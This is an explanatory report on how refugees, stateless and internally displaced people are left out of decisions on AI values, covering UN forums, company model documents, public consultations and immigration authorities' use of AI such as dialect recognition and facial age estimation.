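# Refugees and stateless people in decisions about the values of AI systems

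## Who are refugees and stateless people, and why does representation through states miss them?

AI value-setting means deciding what AI systems should aim at, permit and refuse. Governments do some of this through law, diplomats do some in international forums, companies write rules for the models they build, and occasionally someone consults the public. Most of these processes rest on the assumption that a person has a state that will speak for them abroad and let them vote at home. Refugees, stateless people and people displaced inside their own countries often have no such state. The reasons differ from group to group, and so do the possible remedies.

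### The legal categories

Goodwin-Gill writes in his introduction to the *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* that in the 1920s people commonly treated refugees and the stateless as one group, because no government protected them. After the Second World War, two treaties separated them.

Article 1 of the 1951 refugee treaty defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution over race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot, or out of fear will not, rely on that country's protection. It also covers people with no nationality who are outside the country where they used to live. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, publishes the treaty as the *Convention and Protocol relating to the Status of Refugees*. The treaty originally covered only people who had fled because of events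 before 1951, but the 1967 Protocol removed that limit. African states widened the definition in their own 1969 convention to include people who flee external aggression, occupation, foreign domination or serious public disorder, according to the text on the website of IHRDA, an African human rights organisation. *Global Trends*, UNHCR's statistical report of June 2026, profiles refugees including Eric, a Congolese secondary-school student in Rwanda's Kigeme camp.

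An asylum-seeker is someone who has asked for protection and is waiting for a decision. The 1951 Convention does not define the term separately, because the term describes a stage in a procedure. A person can meet the definition of a refugee and still spend years as an asylum-seeker. Asma, from Sudan, was an asylum-seeker in Libya when she and her baby daughter boarded an evacuation flight to Rwanda in 2025.

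Internally displaced people have had to leave their homes but have not crossed an international border. This definition comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement* (1998), which are guidance and not a treaty. It includes people who flee disasters as well as war or abuse. Since October 2025, for example, families escaping violence in Sudan's West Kordofan have made dangerous journeys on foot to White Nile State, elsewhere in their own country.

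The 1954 *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers a national under the operation of its law. The Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion's *The World's Stateless* (2014) explains that someone who qualifies for a nationality on paper may still be stateless because the authorities do not treat them as a national. The Rohingya of Myanmar are the largest known stateless group, and more than a million of them live in Kutupalong camp in Bangladesh, most since the violence of 2017. Many other stateless people have not been displaced, including 931,000 in Côte d'Ivoire and 610,300 in Thailand.

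### How many people, and why the groups do not add up

UNHCR's figures for the end of 2025 are these:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Refugees and others needing international protection, under UNHCR's mandate | 35.6 million |
| Palestine refugees, under the mandate of a separate UN agency, UNRWA | 6 million |
| Asylum-seekers | 9 million |
| People internally displaced by conflict or violence | 68.7 million |
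| All displaced people | 117.8 million |
| Stateless people, as reported | 4.5 million |

UNHCR's 35.6 million refugees and UNRWA's 6 million make 41.6 million. With asylum-seekers and internally displaced people, the sum is 119.3 million, 1.5 million more than the published total. Most of the difference is in Gaza, where UNRWA estimates that 70 per cent of the 2 million displaced people were already Palestine refugees. UNHCR counts them only once.

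About 1.6 million of the 4.5 million stateless people are also displaced, most of them Rohingya, so adding the 4.5 million to the 117.8 million displaced people would count them twice. Without the double counting, roughly 120.7 million people are displaced, stateless or both. That figure leaves out the 13.6 million people whom disasters had displaced within their countries, who fit the Guiding Principles' definition but are not in UNHCR's total.

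The number of displaced people fell by 4 per cent in 2025, the first fall in a decade, but many people went back under pressure or to places that were still dangerous.

The stateless figure is by far the least reliable in the table. UNHCR compiles it from 100 countries, and it includes people of undetermined nationality, who lack proof of any nationality and may have links to several states. About half of all countries report nothing on statelessness, according to the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Global Overview*, and some others report only part of the stateless population they know about. In *UNHCR Statistical Reporting on Statelessness*, a technical paper for the agency, Chen, Nahmias and Steinmueller (2019) named China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria among the countries with suspected stateless populations that did not report. Those four countries held 42 per cent of the world's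 population.

Countries that report figures on stateless people also miss some of them. The most common government source is an administrative register, and many registers list only stateless people with a residence permit and so omit those with no papers. Some governments look for statelessness in only one ethnic group. The Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion found that others deliberately deny it by insisting that the people concerned belong to another country. Many stateless people do not think of themselves as stateless, or would rather not draw attention to it.

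For years UNHCR dealt with these gaps by using a second, larger figure of at least 10 million stateless people alongside its tally. In 2014 the tally was about 3.5 million, from 75 countries, and there was no full breakdown of the rest. Chen and colleagues conceded that the 10 million figure wasn't based on a robust or transparent demographic method. *Improving statistics on statelessness*, from the Joint Data Center that UNHCR runs with the World Bank, describes the figure as "unverified". UNHCR later dropped it from its annual report, as the Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion noted, and said only that the total was in the millions.

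The Institute's own estimate is at least 15 million. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to end statelessness* (2014) gives the arithmetic, adding 1.5 million stateless refugees and 3.5 million stateless Palestinians to UNHCR's 10 million, which had left out both groups. The Institute was right that these people were missing, but any error in the 10 million carries over into its total. It did check the 10 million region by region. In sub-Saharan Africa, for instance, UNHCR had figures for only four of 47 countries, adding up to 721,303 people, and the Institute thought the true number was probably more than double. That is a reasonable judgement, but it is based on scattered sources rather than a count. The 15 million also can't be updated by substituting newer figures, because UNHCR now includes Rohingya refugees among the stateless, so some of the 1.5 million are already in the 4.5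 million.

The true number of stateless people is higher than 4.5 million, probably a good deal higher, and nobody has a sound way of telling by how much. The UN Statistical Commission adopted common standards for counting stateless people in 2023, as the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Strengthening statelessness data* records, yet the number of reporting countries fell from 101 to 100 between 2024 and 2025. The difficulty is partly political, because the count relies on governments to report people they may prefer not to acknowledge. Representation through states relies on the same governments to bring these people forward.

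### Three failures of representation

No government has a duty to speak for a stateless person as its national. The 1954 Convention fills part of this gap. Under article 25, the state where a stateless person lives must arrange the certificates and other official help that a home state would ordinarily supply, and under article 27 it must issue identity papers to those without a valid travel document. These provisions replace help that a consulate would give, but the treaty provides no substitute for a foreign ministry or a member of parliament. Article 15, on the right of association, covers only trade unions and non-political, non-profit associations.

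Most refugees still have a nationality, but their state persecutes or abandons them. Even if all 6 million Palestine refugees, and all 1.6 million people counted as both displaced and stateless, were refugees without a nationality, some 34 million other refugees would still have one. Syrian refugees, for example, remain Syrian, and in a meeting of states the Syrian delegation formally speaks for them. But a refugee is by definition someone who cannot or dare not rely on that government's protection. Under article 1C of the 1951 Convention, a person who voluntarily takes up the protection of their country of nationality again ceases to be a refugee, so asking their own government for help could weaken their claim to asylum.

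Internally displaced people remain citizens and formally have the same rights as anyone else in their country. The Guiding Principles place the primary duty of protection on national authorities and bar discrimination against displaced people in the right to vote, including access to the means of using it. But governments often fail to protect them or uphold these rights. Cohen (2013) wrote that in the years before the Principles, governments often had neither the capacity nor the willingness to look after their displaced citizens, while the 1951 Convention did not apply to people who had not crossed a border.

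States that lack capacity are easy to find today. More than three in five of Sudan's 9.1 million internally displaced people are in Darfur, where the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group at war with the army, captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. In the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the armed group M23 forced the closure of the displacement settlements around Goma. The two governments might speak on behalf of these citizens, but they have little contact with them.

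Displacement alone does not show that a person has lost their representative, because some people who flee have a government that is neither hostile nor absent. At the end of 2025, there were 5.2 million Ukrainian refugees and 3.7 million internally displaced Ukrainians. They had fled an international war, and their state still has strong reasons to speak up for them.

A host state is the country where a refugee or stateless person lives. Article 2 of the 1951 Refugee Convention requires refugees to obey the host state's laws. The Convention gives them rights that include access to the courts, elementary schooling, public relief and identity papers, but not the right to vote. Article 5 leaves host states free to grant more rights than the Convention requires, so they could let refugees vote, but they have no duty to do so.

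This lack of representation matters more because exile is usually long. Some 70 per cent of refugees under UNHCR's mandate are in what the agency calls protracted situations, where exile has lasted five years or more with no solution in sight. In Eastern and Southern Africa, the median time that people spent registered as refugees or asylum-seekers between 2001 and 2025 was just under 16 years, long enough to miss three or four general elections. Few refugees become citizens. In 2025, the 29 countries that reported such data naturalised or gave permanent residence to 93,500 refugees, about one for every 380 under UNHCR's mandate. UNHCR describes the case of William, who fled Angola at seven and is now 60. He has raised a family and built a business in Zambia, but his former refugee status still restricts his movements, and neither country recognises his children as citizens.

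One person can face several of these failures at once. A Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh has no nationality, fled persecution in Myanmar and cannot vote where she lives. The failures also call for different remedies. The right to vote in Colombian elections would help the 2.8 million Venezuelans there, but a displaced family in Darfur already has the right to vote and lacks a safe way to use it. Citizenship would solve most of the problem for a stateless person in Côte d'Ivoire, while a Syrian refugee in Türkiye is already a citizen of Syria and has had to live without its protection. Any proposal to give "refugees and stateless people" a say over AI needs to specify which of these people it would reach.

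### Standing and consultation

Standing is a recognised entitlement to be heard in a decision, whereas consultation depends on an invitation that may not be repeated. Standing need not include a vote. At the Geneva conference that adopted the 1951 Convention, 26 governments took part as full members, and the UN High Commissioner for Refugees joined the deliberations without a vote. Non-governmental organisations with recognised status at the UN could not vote either, but the rules of procedure gave them a modest form of standing, the right to submit written or oral statements. The lists of participants include no delegation of refugees. Delegates could ask refugees for their opinion but did not have to.

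The same test applies to AI. A company that surveys refugees about how its model should behave has consulted them, and may have done so carefully and to good effect. But refugees would have standing only if a rule required the company to hear them again the next time it changed the model, even if it expected to dislike their answer.

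## Where are the values of AI systems decided, and who can get in?

Until 2026, most international talks on AI took place in forums with limited membership. The G7, the G20 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, have all worked on AI principles, and their member governments decide who else may attend. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, contrasts these comparatively exclusive forums with the yearly UN meeting that began in July 2026. AI companies write the documents that their models learn to follow, and occasionally ask the public about them. Refugees and stateless people can take part in some of these processes, but hardly ever in that capacity.

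### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither deals with military AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be useful to policymakers without prescribing policy, so the members influence which harms governments hear about but don't decide what AI systems should do.

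The resolution required the UN Secretary-General to hold an open call for candidates and recommend 40 of them to the General Assembly, which makes the appointments. He had to look for expertise in AI and related fields and a balance of regions and genders, and give due consideration to member states' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

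These rules do not exclude a stateless scientist, who would not count towards any country's limit of two. But a government is unlikely to nominate a stateless scientist, and the criteria do not include experience of displacement. UNHCR also cannot put forward one of its own specialists, because the rules bar UN employees.

More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, or about 65 for each place. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, and that the Trump administration complained that the selection was not transparent. The members' terms run until February 2029, as Minkara notes for the UN's information centre in Washington. Until then the panel may informally consult outside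 experts, including refugees, but it has no duty to consult refugees.

### Getting into the Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports delegations from 163 countries, over 3,000 participants and more than 1,000 organisations. These figures are probably the safest, since they match those in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, spoke of 2,200 participants and 1,800 entities the day after it. None of these counts lists refugees or stateless people separately.

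Governments attended through their UN missions, and everyone else had to attend through an organisation. The United Nations registration page ruled out individual participation "without formal organizational affiliation", and CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* says the same rule barred people acting solely in a personal capacity. Applicants from NGOs, universities and companies had to upload a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department. Every participant also had to supply a copy of a valid passport or national identity document. The organisers then reviewed each request, but the page gave no criteria for this review and mentioned no appeal process.

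An established refugee-led organisation could produce the letter, but the identity document is harder to provide. Article 28 of the 1951 Refugee Convention provides for host states to issue travel documents to refugees who are lawfully staying there, and the 1954 Convention has a matching article for stateless people. These documents are neither national passports nor national identity cards, and the registration page did not list them. The organisers may well have accepted them, but nothing in the published rule assured holders of that. A refugee could try to use a passport from their country of origin instead, but applying to that government for one can put their refugee status at risk.

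Internally displaced people are still citizens, so they could meet the rule if they kept their papers. CADE lists UN observers among those who could attend, and the State of Palestine is an observer. Palestinians might therefore get in through its delegation, but the Rohingya have no such delegation.

Registering for a meeting does not give anyone the right to enter the host country. TimesLIVE's *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (2025) describes Roaa, a 24-year-old who left Sudan when civil war began in 2023 and was living in the Middle East. She had led her group's preparations for international talks in Bonn. She spent hundreds of dollars and nearly two months on a visa application, which the authorities rejected in less than 48 hours. Germany and Switzerland issue the same kind of short-stay visa under common European rules, so an applicant like her would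 have faced much the same test to attend the Dialogue in Geneva, though her case does not show how many people missed it.

The UN offered some help with travel. Four donors, including two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry, supported selected participants from developing countries. Many refugees live in developing countries, so some might have qualified, but funding would not have helped anyone who was refused a visa.

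Written comments were the most open way to take part. Before the meeting, the UN invited them from governments, organisations and individuals, and received 1,532. People could contribute without travelling to Geneva. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. They add that it is unclear how far the organisers will act on the suggestions.

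At least one submission mentioned stateless people. The questionnaire asked which voices were underrepresented in discussions of AI governance, and the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian organisation that works on digital access, listed nine groups. *Advancing Inclusive, Rights-Based, and Community-Centered AI Governance* (Kanjilal, 2026) records "Refugees and stateless persons" as the eighth. Submissions closed on 30 April, so the organisers had this answer more than two months before the meeting.

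### Who was missing in Geneva

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published at the end of July, five coalitions of civil society groups judged that several critical voices, "including those of women and Indigenous Peoples", had been insufficiently represented. For the next meeting, they asked for special attention to organisations of ethnic groups, Indigenous Peoples, small-scale food producers, workers, women and girls, LGBTIQ+ people and young people. They also asked the UN secretariat to help critical voices obtain visas, especially those from the Global South.

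The coalitions' assessment does not name refugees, internally displaced people or stateless people. Its phrase "under-documented populations" refers, in context, to people about whom AI developers have little data, such as the 2.2 billion who are offline, rather than to people without papers. Some of the coalitions' requests would still help displaced people, especially those about visas and continuing online consultations.

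Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the meeting with Tammsaar, also named groups that were missing. According to the Global Network Initiative, she acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were absent, partly because of language barriers, and urged civil society to organise so that they would be there next time. Participants in a discussion at the same event said that the people most affected by AI had been largely absent. They proposed a citizens' track alongside the official one, with a published casebook of participatory work.

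The co-chairs' official summary came out on 8 September and runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need to cooperate. In these four areas, the co-chairs single out only children as a group and do not mention refugees or stateless people.

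These omissions are probably oversights rather than signs of hostility. People at a meeting tend to notice the absence of groups whose representatives they know from other meetings, and to overlook groups that have never had a delegation.

Government delegations did not reliably make up for this. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements by Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes Bangladesh and many other refugee-hosting states. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did call for AI grounded in human rights law.

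### What happens in New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The UN has not yet published the registration rules, so it could still add refugee travel documents to those it accepts.

New York may be harder to reach than Geneva. In June 2025, the United States suspended entry for most nationals of 12 countries, including Afghanistan, Myanmar, Somalia and Sudan, which millions of people have fled. If such restrictions still apply next May, a refugee from one of those countries could be refused entry even with an organisation, a letter and an accepted document.

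The Geneva meeting was not a negotiation, and its co-chairs' summary is not binding. For the 2027 meeting, the new co-chairs must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these will feed into a high-level review in September 2027 of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

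Resolution 79/325 makes these consultations intergovernmental. The co-chairs must take account of contributions from other stakeholders, but only governments can agree on a text. Other stakeholders therefore have less access at the stage that might produce one. A refugee-led organisation that wanted to influence the text would do better to approach friendly governments before May than to wait for a speaking slot in New York.

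That text's influence is uncertain. Aneja and Gupta argue that the UN lacks the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or on its edge. Several leading AI companies are American, and their models' behavior today depends much more on the companies' own documents than on the Dialogue.

### How companies write down what their models should do

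The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 sets out how its Claude models should behave and why, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic's staff wrote it, took comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and said that they would probably keep consulting specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Anyone can read and criticise either document. Neither company has bound itself to hear any particular group before the next revision, so refugees, like everyone else outside the companies, have no guaranteed say in it.

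People outside the companies also influence models through paid feedback. In the most common method, raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices and uses its predictions to adjust the main model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that these raters have often come from narrow groups such as crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. Developers also average the raters' choices into a single score, which hides disagreement. A refugee could do this work if a contractor hired them, but only as a worker following the developer's instructions.

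### Four attempts to ask the public

Researchers and companies have tried to involve the public more by asking people directly what values AI systems should have. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to propose rules for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. The researchers balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers then trained an experimental model on the statements that won support across groups with different opinions.

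When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research. That is mildly encouraging for other minorities, because a general sample of the public came up with a rule that protects a particular group. But disabled people are a large group and most Americans know some of them, while far fewer have met a stateless person.

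OpenAI ran its own exercise, called "collective alignment", in 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec and found broad agreement. Where participants disagreed with the document, the company decided which changes to adopt and revised some of those parts.

PRISM, a research dataset that Kirk, Whitefield, Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, contains the answers of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. One question asked them to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe in two to five sentences how it should behave. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the replies, only truthfulness came close to majority support, at 49 per cent. Most other values appeared in fewer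 than a quarter of the replies. If even this fairly connected group wants such different things, its answers cannot be assumed to cover what people in a refugee camp would want.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions about AI. Each round involves roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. The series is not connected to the UN meeting of almost the same name.

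| Exercise | Participants | What the organisers recorded about place |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults | Region of the United States |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Country of residence |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Country of birth and country of residence |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people per round | Country or region the person most identifies with |

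None of the four recorded whether a participant was displaced or had a nationality. PRISM comes closest, because its data can be used to identify people who live outside the country where they were born. But that category would include both a Syrian refugee in Germany and a French banker in London. It would also miss everyone displaced inside their own country and the many stateless people who have never moved. A Rohingya participant might well answer "Myanmar" to the question in the Global Dialogues, and the organisers would then count her with the citizens of a state that does not accept her as one.

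The sample for Collective Constitutional AI consisted of US adults, although Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say it included only US citizens. A few refugees may therefore have taken part, but nobody can tell whether any did, in this exercise or in the other three.

Organisers have legitimate reasons not to ask about refugee status. It is sensitive information, and a leak could put someone in danger. Making the question optional would solve part of this problem. Without asking, organisers cannot claim to have heard from displaced people or find out whether their answers differ from everyone else's.

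### What a sample of 1,000 people would contain

Suppose an organiser could draw 1,000 people at random from the world population of about 8.2 billion. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the sample would contain an average of 1,000 × *p* of its members, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. For reported stateless people, *p* is 4.5 million divided by 8.2 billion, or 0.055 per cent. The table gives the results for displaced people and for three estimates of the number of stateless people.

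| Group | Estimated size | Expected number in the sample | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced people | 117.8 million | 14.4 | About 1 in 2 million |
| Stateless people, as reported | 4.5 million | 0.5 | 58% |
| Stateless people, if there are 10 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 30% |
| Stateless people, on the Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion's estimate | 15 million | 1.8 | 16% |

If the reported figure is right, even a perfectly random sample of the size most of these exercises used would probably include no stateless people. An organiser would need to sample about 5,500 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

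Displaced people would almost certainly be present, but 14 are too few to give a reliable estimate of displaced people's views. If half of the 14 supported a rule, the usual margin of error would be about 26 percentage points either way. To reduce it to 10 points, an organiser would need about 100 displaced respondents, which would require a random sample of about 7,000 people. Reaching 100 stateless respondents would require a sample of about 180,000, or 82,000 if there are ten million stateless people.

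Real online panels do worse than this because they recruit only adults who have signed up for paid tasks, live in a country where the panel company operates, and have a device, an internet connection and a way to receive money. PRISM also required English. Displaced people are less likely than others to meet several of these conditions.

Country quotas do not ensure that refugees are included. Suppose an organiser sets aside 50 places for people living in Bangladesh, a country of roughly 175 million. More than a million Rohingya refugees live there, so even a random draw would include only about 0.3 of them on average. A panel company would fill all 50 places with Bangladeshi citizens and still meet its quota.

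Some panels may contain more refugees than this reasoning suggests, particularly educated refugees in Europe and North America who look for work online. An organiser would still learn little from these refugees about people in Darfur or Kutupalong.

Stateless people are hard to sample representatively because national counts of them are too patchy to provide a reliable population to draw from. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call finding more representative samples relatively straightforward, at least compared with the other difficulties of learning what people want from AI. That may be true for balancing countries, ages or genders, but it is too optimistic for stateless people. Even when proportional sampling works, it gives displaced people a weight of 1.4 per cent in any average, so an organiser who wants to know what they think has to seek them out.

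## How is AI already used on refugees, migrants and stateless people?

Many immigration authorities use AI at several points between a person's departure and the decision on their claim. Some of these systems only help officials plan. Others affect whether an officer believes a particular person, who may never learn that software was involved. Immigration authorities usually know whether the people they deal with are refugees, which the organisers of public consultations on AI rarely know about their participants.

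### Before and at the border

Governments use AI to forecast how many people will arrive. A model developed by the EU's asylum agency uses data on conflict and other events in countries of origin, internet searches there, irregular crossings of the EU's border and past asylum decisions. It predicts how many asylum applications each EU country will receive from each country of origin over the next four weeks. An error does not directly harm any one applicant, because the forecast is about groups. With a few weeks' warning, a government can open reception centres and book interpreters, which shortens waits, but it can also send more border guards.

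Biometric matching is used to identify individuals. When someone asks for asylum in the EU, an official takes their fingerprints, and software reduces each print to a set of numerical features. The software compares these features with those of prints in Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, and returns any prints that are similar enough. A match can show that the person already applied in another member state, which may then have to handle the claim. EU rules that have applied since June 2026 add facial images to the database and lower the minimum age for collecting biometrics from 14 to six.

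Matching records can help someone who has lost their papers to show who they are. But the operator has to choose how similar two records must be to count as a match. A loose setting can attach another person's history to an applicant, while a strict one misses true matches. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that false matches are more common for Black and Asian faces, and for Black women in particular. Records can also be passed on to others, as when data that UNHCR had collected from Rohingya refugees reached Myanmar's government through Bangladesh.

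Risk scoring sorts people by how closely officials should look at them. From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, based partly on nationality. It was meant to clear simple applications quickly and leave officers more time for difficult ones. Critics objected that officers who examine one nationality more closely will find more reasons to refuse its applicants, and that those refusals then raise the nationality's risk rating. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020 after two campaign groups challenged it in court. A 2018 EU law provides for automated screening of travellers who don't need a visa.

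### Dialect recognition in Germany

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has asked some applicants without papers to describe a picture over the telephone for about two minutes, to help establish where they come from. Software compares the recording with samples of known dialects and returns a percentage for each likely dialect. The case officer can use the result to decide what to ask in the interview.

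Testing an applicant's dialect with software is much quicker than commissioning a report from a linguist, and every applicant takes the same test. The office has put the software's accuracy for Arabic dialects at about 80 per cent in its early use and about 85 per cent later. Even at the higher figure, about 150 of every 1,000 applicants tested would get a wrong result, which an officer might read as a sign of lying.

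Even when the software identifies a stateless person's dialect correctly, the result can mislead the office about their nationality. Syrians, Lebanese, Jordanians and Palestinians all speak Levantine Arabic, so a stateless Palestinian who grew up in Damascus would probably get the same result as a Syrian neighbour.

### Estimating age from a photograph

A teenager who reaches the UK alone and without documents may have to persuade an immigration officer that they are under 18. According to the Home Office's public guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), if an officer doubts a person's age, the Home Office treats them as an adult only when two officers independently find that their appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone "significantly over 18". Otherwise, it treats them as a child and sends them to a local authority for a fuller assessment.

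In July 2025, the UK government told Parliament that facial age estimation was likely to be the most cost-effective way to improve these decisions. It later dropped the idea of X-rays and scans. In May 2026 it chose an algorithm from Cognitec, a German facial recognition company. TRT Afrika reports that the contract, with the IT supplier Akhter Computers, is worth £322,000. The Home Office is testing the technology through 2026 and plans to introduce it at the border in 2027.

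Developers train an age-estimation algorithm on a very large number of photographs of people whose ages they know. The algorithm then converts a new photograph into numbers and returns an estimated age within seconds. Unlike facial recognition, it does not identify the person or search a database.

The case for biometric age estimation starts from the weakness of the present system, in which officers work under pressure and have little to check their impressions against. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that officers assessed 1,885 people as adults between July and December 2025, and that 17 per cent of them later turned out to be children. Officials sent only a little over half of the 1,885 for a full assessment, so other mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

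The results of an earlier inspection look worse. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026), an article on a refugee law blog, describes a sample of 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people in the sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. Those 29 were probably among the more doubtful cases, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of all such decisions are wrong. Officers also mistake adults for children, which can place an adult among children in care.

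An accurate second opinion might therefore help. The Home Office concedes that even the best systems at estimating age are out by about two and a half years on average for people aged 16 to 18. Its internal tests look less reassuring than its guide. *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, drew on a leaked Home Office report of April 2025 that compared seven algorithms on 2.5 million images. Most images came from visas and residence permits, but about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when disputes about age usually arise. Those photographs were routinely worse than later ones of the same people.

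The best algorithm, which may or may not have been Cognitec's, estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error was twice as large for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and it was 4.6 years for girls from the region. Lighthouse Reports points out that Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025. The Home Office suspected that trauma and hard journeys make people look older, but could not separate that effect from the effect of poor-quality photographs.

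### How often would a 17-year-old count as an adult?

The answer depends mostly on the cut-off age. Shops selling alcohol often ask for proof of age from anyone the software estimates is under 25, because a cut-off of 18 would let too many 17-year-olds through. The Home Office has suggested it could allow a similar margin at the border, but its guide gives no figure.

NIST, the US standards institute, tested Cognitec's April 2026 algorithm, and Lighthouse Reports analysed the results. With a cut-off age of 18, the software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in photographs from the US border, and more than a third in better photographs from immigration offices. According to NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), immigration officers take the border photographs with a webcam, often at an angle or in poor light.

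*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; last updated by NIST in August 2025) gives error rates for 17-year-olds at higher cut-offs. These rates are for an earlier Cognitec algorithm and the better photographs. The first two rows of the table are inferred from the rates for 16-year-olds. The rates for 17-year-olds should be higher, because the error rate at a cut-off of 25 rose between the ages of 16 and 17 for all 33 algorithms in the report.

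| Cut-off | Photographs | 17-year-olds classed as adults, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Border | More than 667 |
| 18 | Immigration office | More than 333 |
| 25 | Immigration office | 27 |
| 28 | Immigration office | 6 |

A cut-off of 25 looks far safer, though poorer photographs would push the rate above 27 per 1,000. That rate is also an average over both sexes and six regions of birth, and it varied widely between groups. It was about 80 per 1,000 for girls from East Africa, a region that in these tests includes Sudan and Somalia, about 40 for boys from West Africa, and about 6 for both East African boys and Eastern European girls. Lighthouse Reports found that raising the cut-off reduces errors overall but widens the relative gap between groups. At a cut-off of 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be counted as an adult, and at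 24 more than ten times as likely.

A high cut-off also makes the tool less useful for its stated purpose. The software estimated that only 125 of every 1,000 20-year-olds were 25 or over, so a cut-off of 25 would miss the other 875. If officers scanned 1,000 people aged 17 and 1,000 aged 20, the software would put 152 of them at 25 or over, and 27 of those (18 per cent) would be children. It would do better with people in their thirties, but officers also find them easier to judge.

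Suppose the software estimates that a 17-year-old is 26, and two officers agree that she is an adult. She goes into adult accommodation, where she may have to share a bedroom with adults she doesn't know, and the Home Office can detain her. Her claim goes through the adult procedure, where, according to Jha, she loses protections that include a responsible adult beside her at the interview, a more generous benefit of the doubt about her credibility, and attention to the kinds of persecution that children suffer. She cannot appeal the initial decision about her age and can challenge it only through judicial review, a court procedure for which she would need a lawyer.

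The Home Office says that officers will decide, not the software, and that they won't use the software when they are satisfied that someone is a child. This is a real but limited safeguard. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. The legal information service EIN reports that the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, warned of new risks to children unless the government adds robust safeguards.

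The software's effect would depend largely on how officers may use its estimates. If two officers were about to class someone as an adult and an estimate of 19 obliged them to reconsider, fewer children might be misjudged as adults. If officers may also use a high estimate to confirm their suspicion that someone is an adult, the software will add errors of its own, and more for some groups than for others. The trials ought to compare officers' decisions with and without the software, because accuracy on photographs alone doesn't show whether it improves those decisions.

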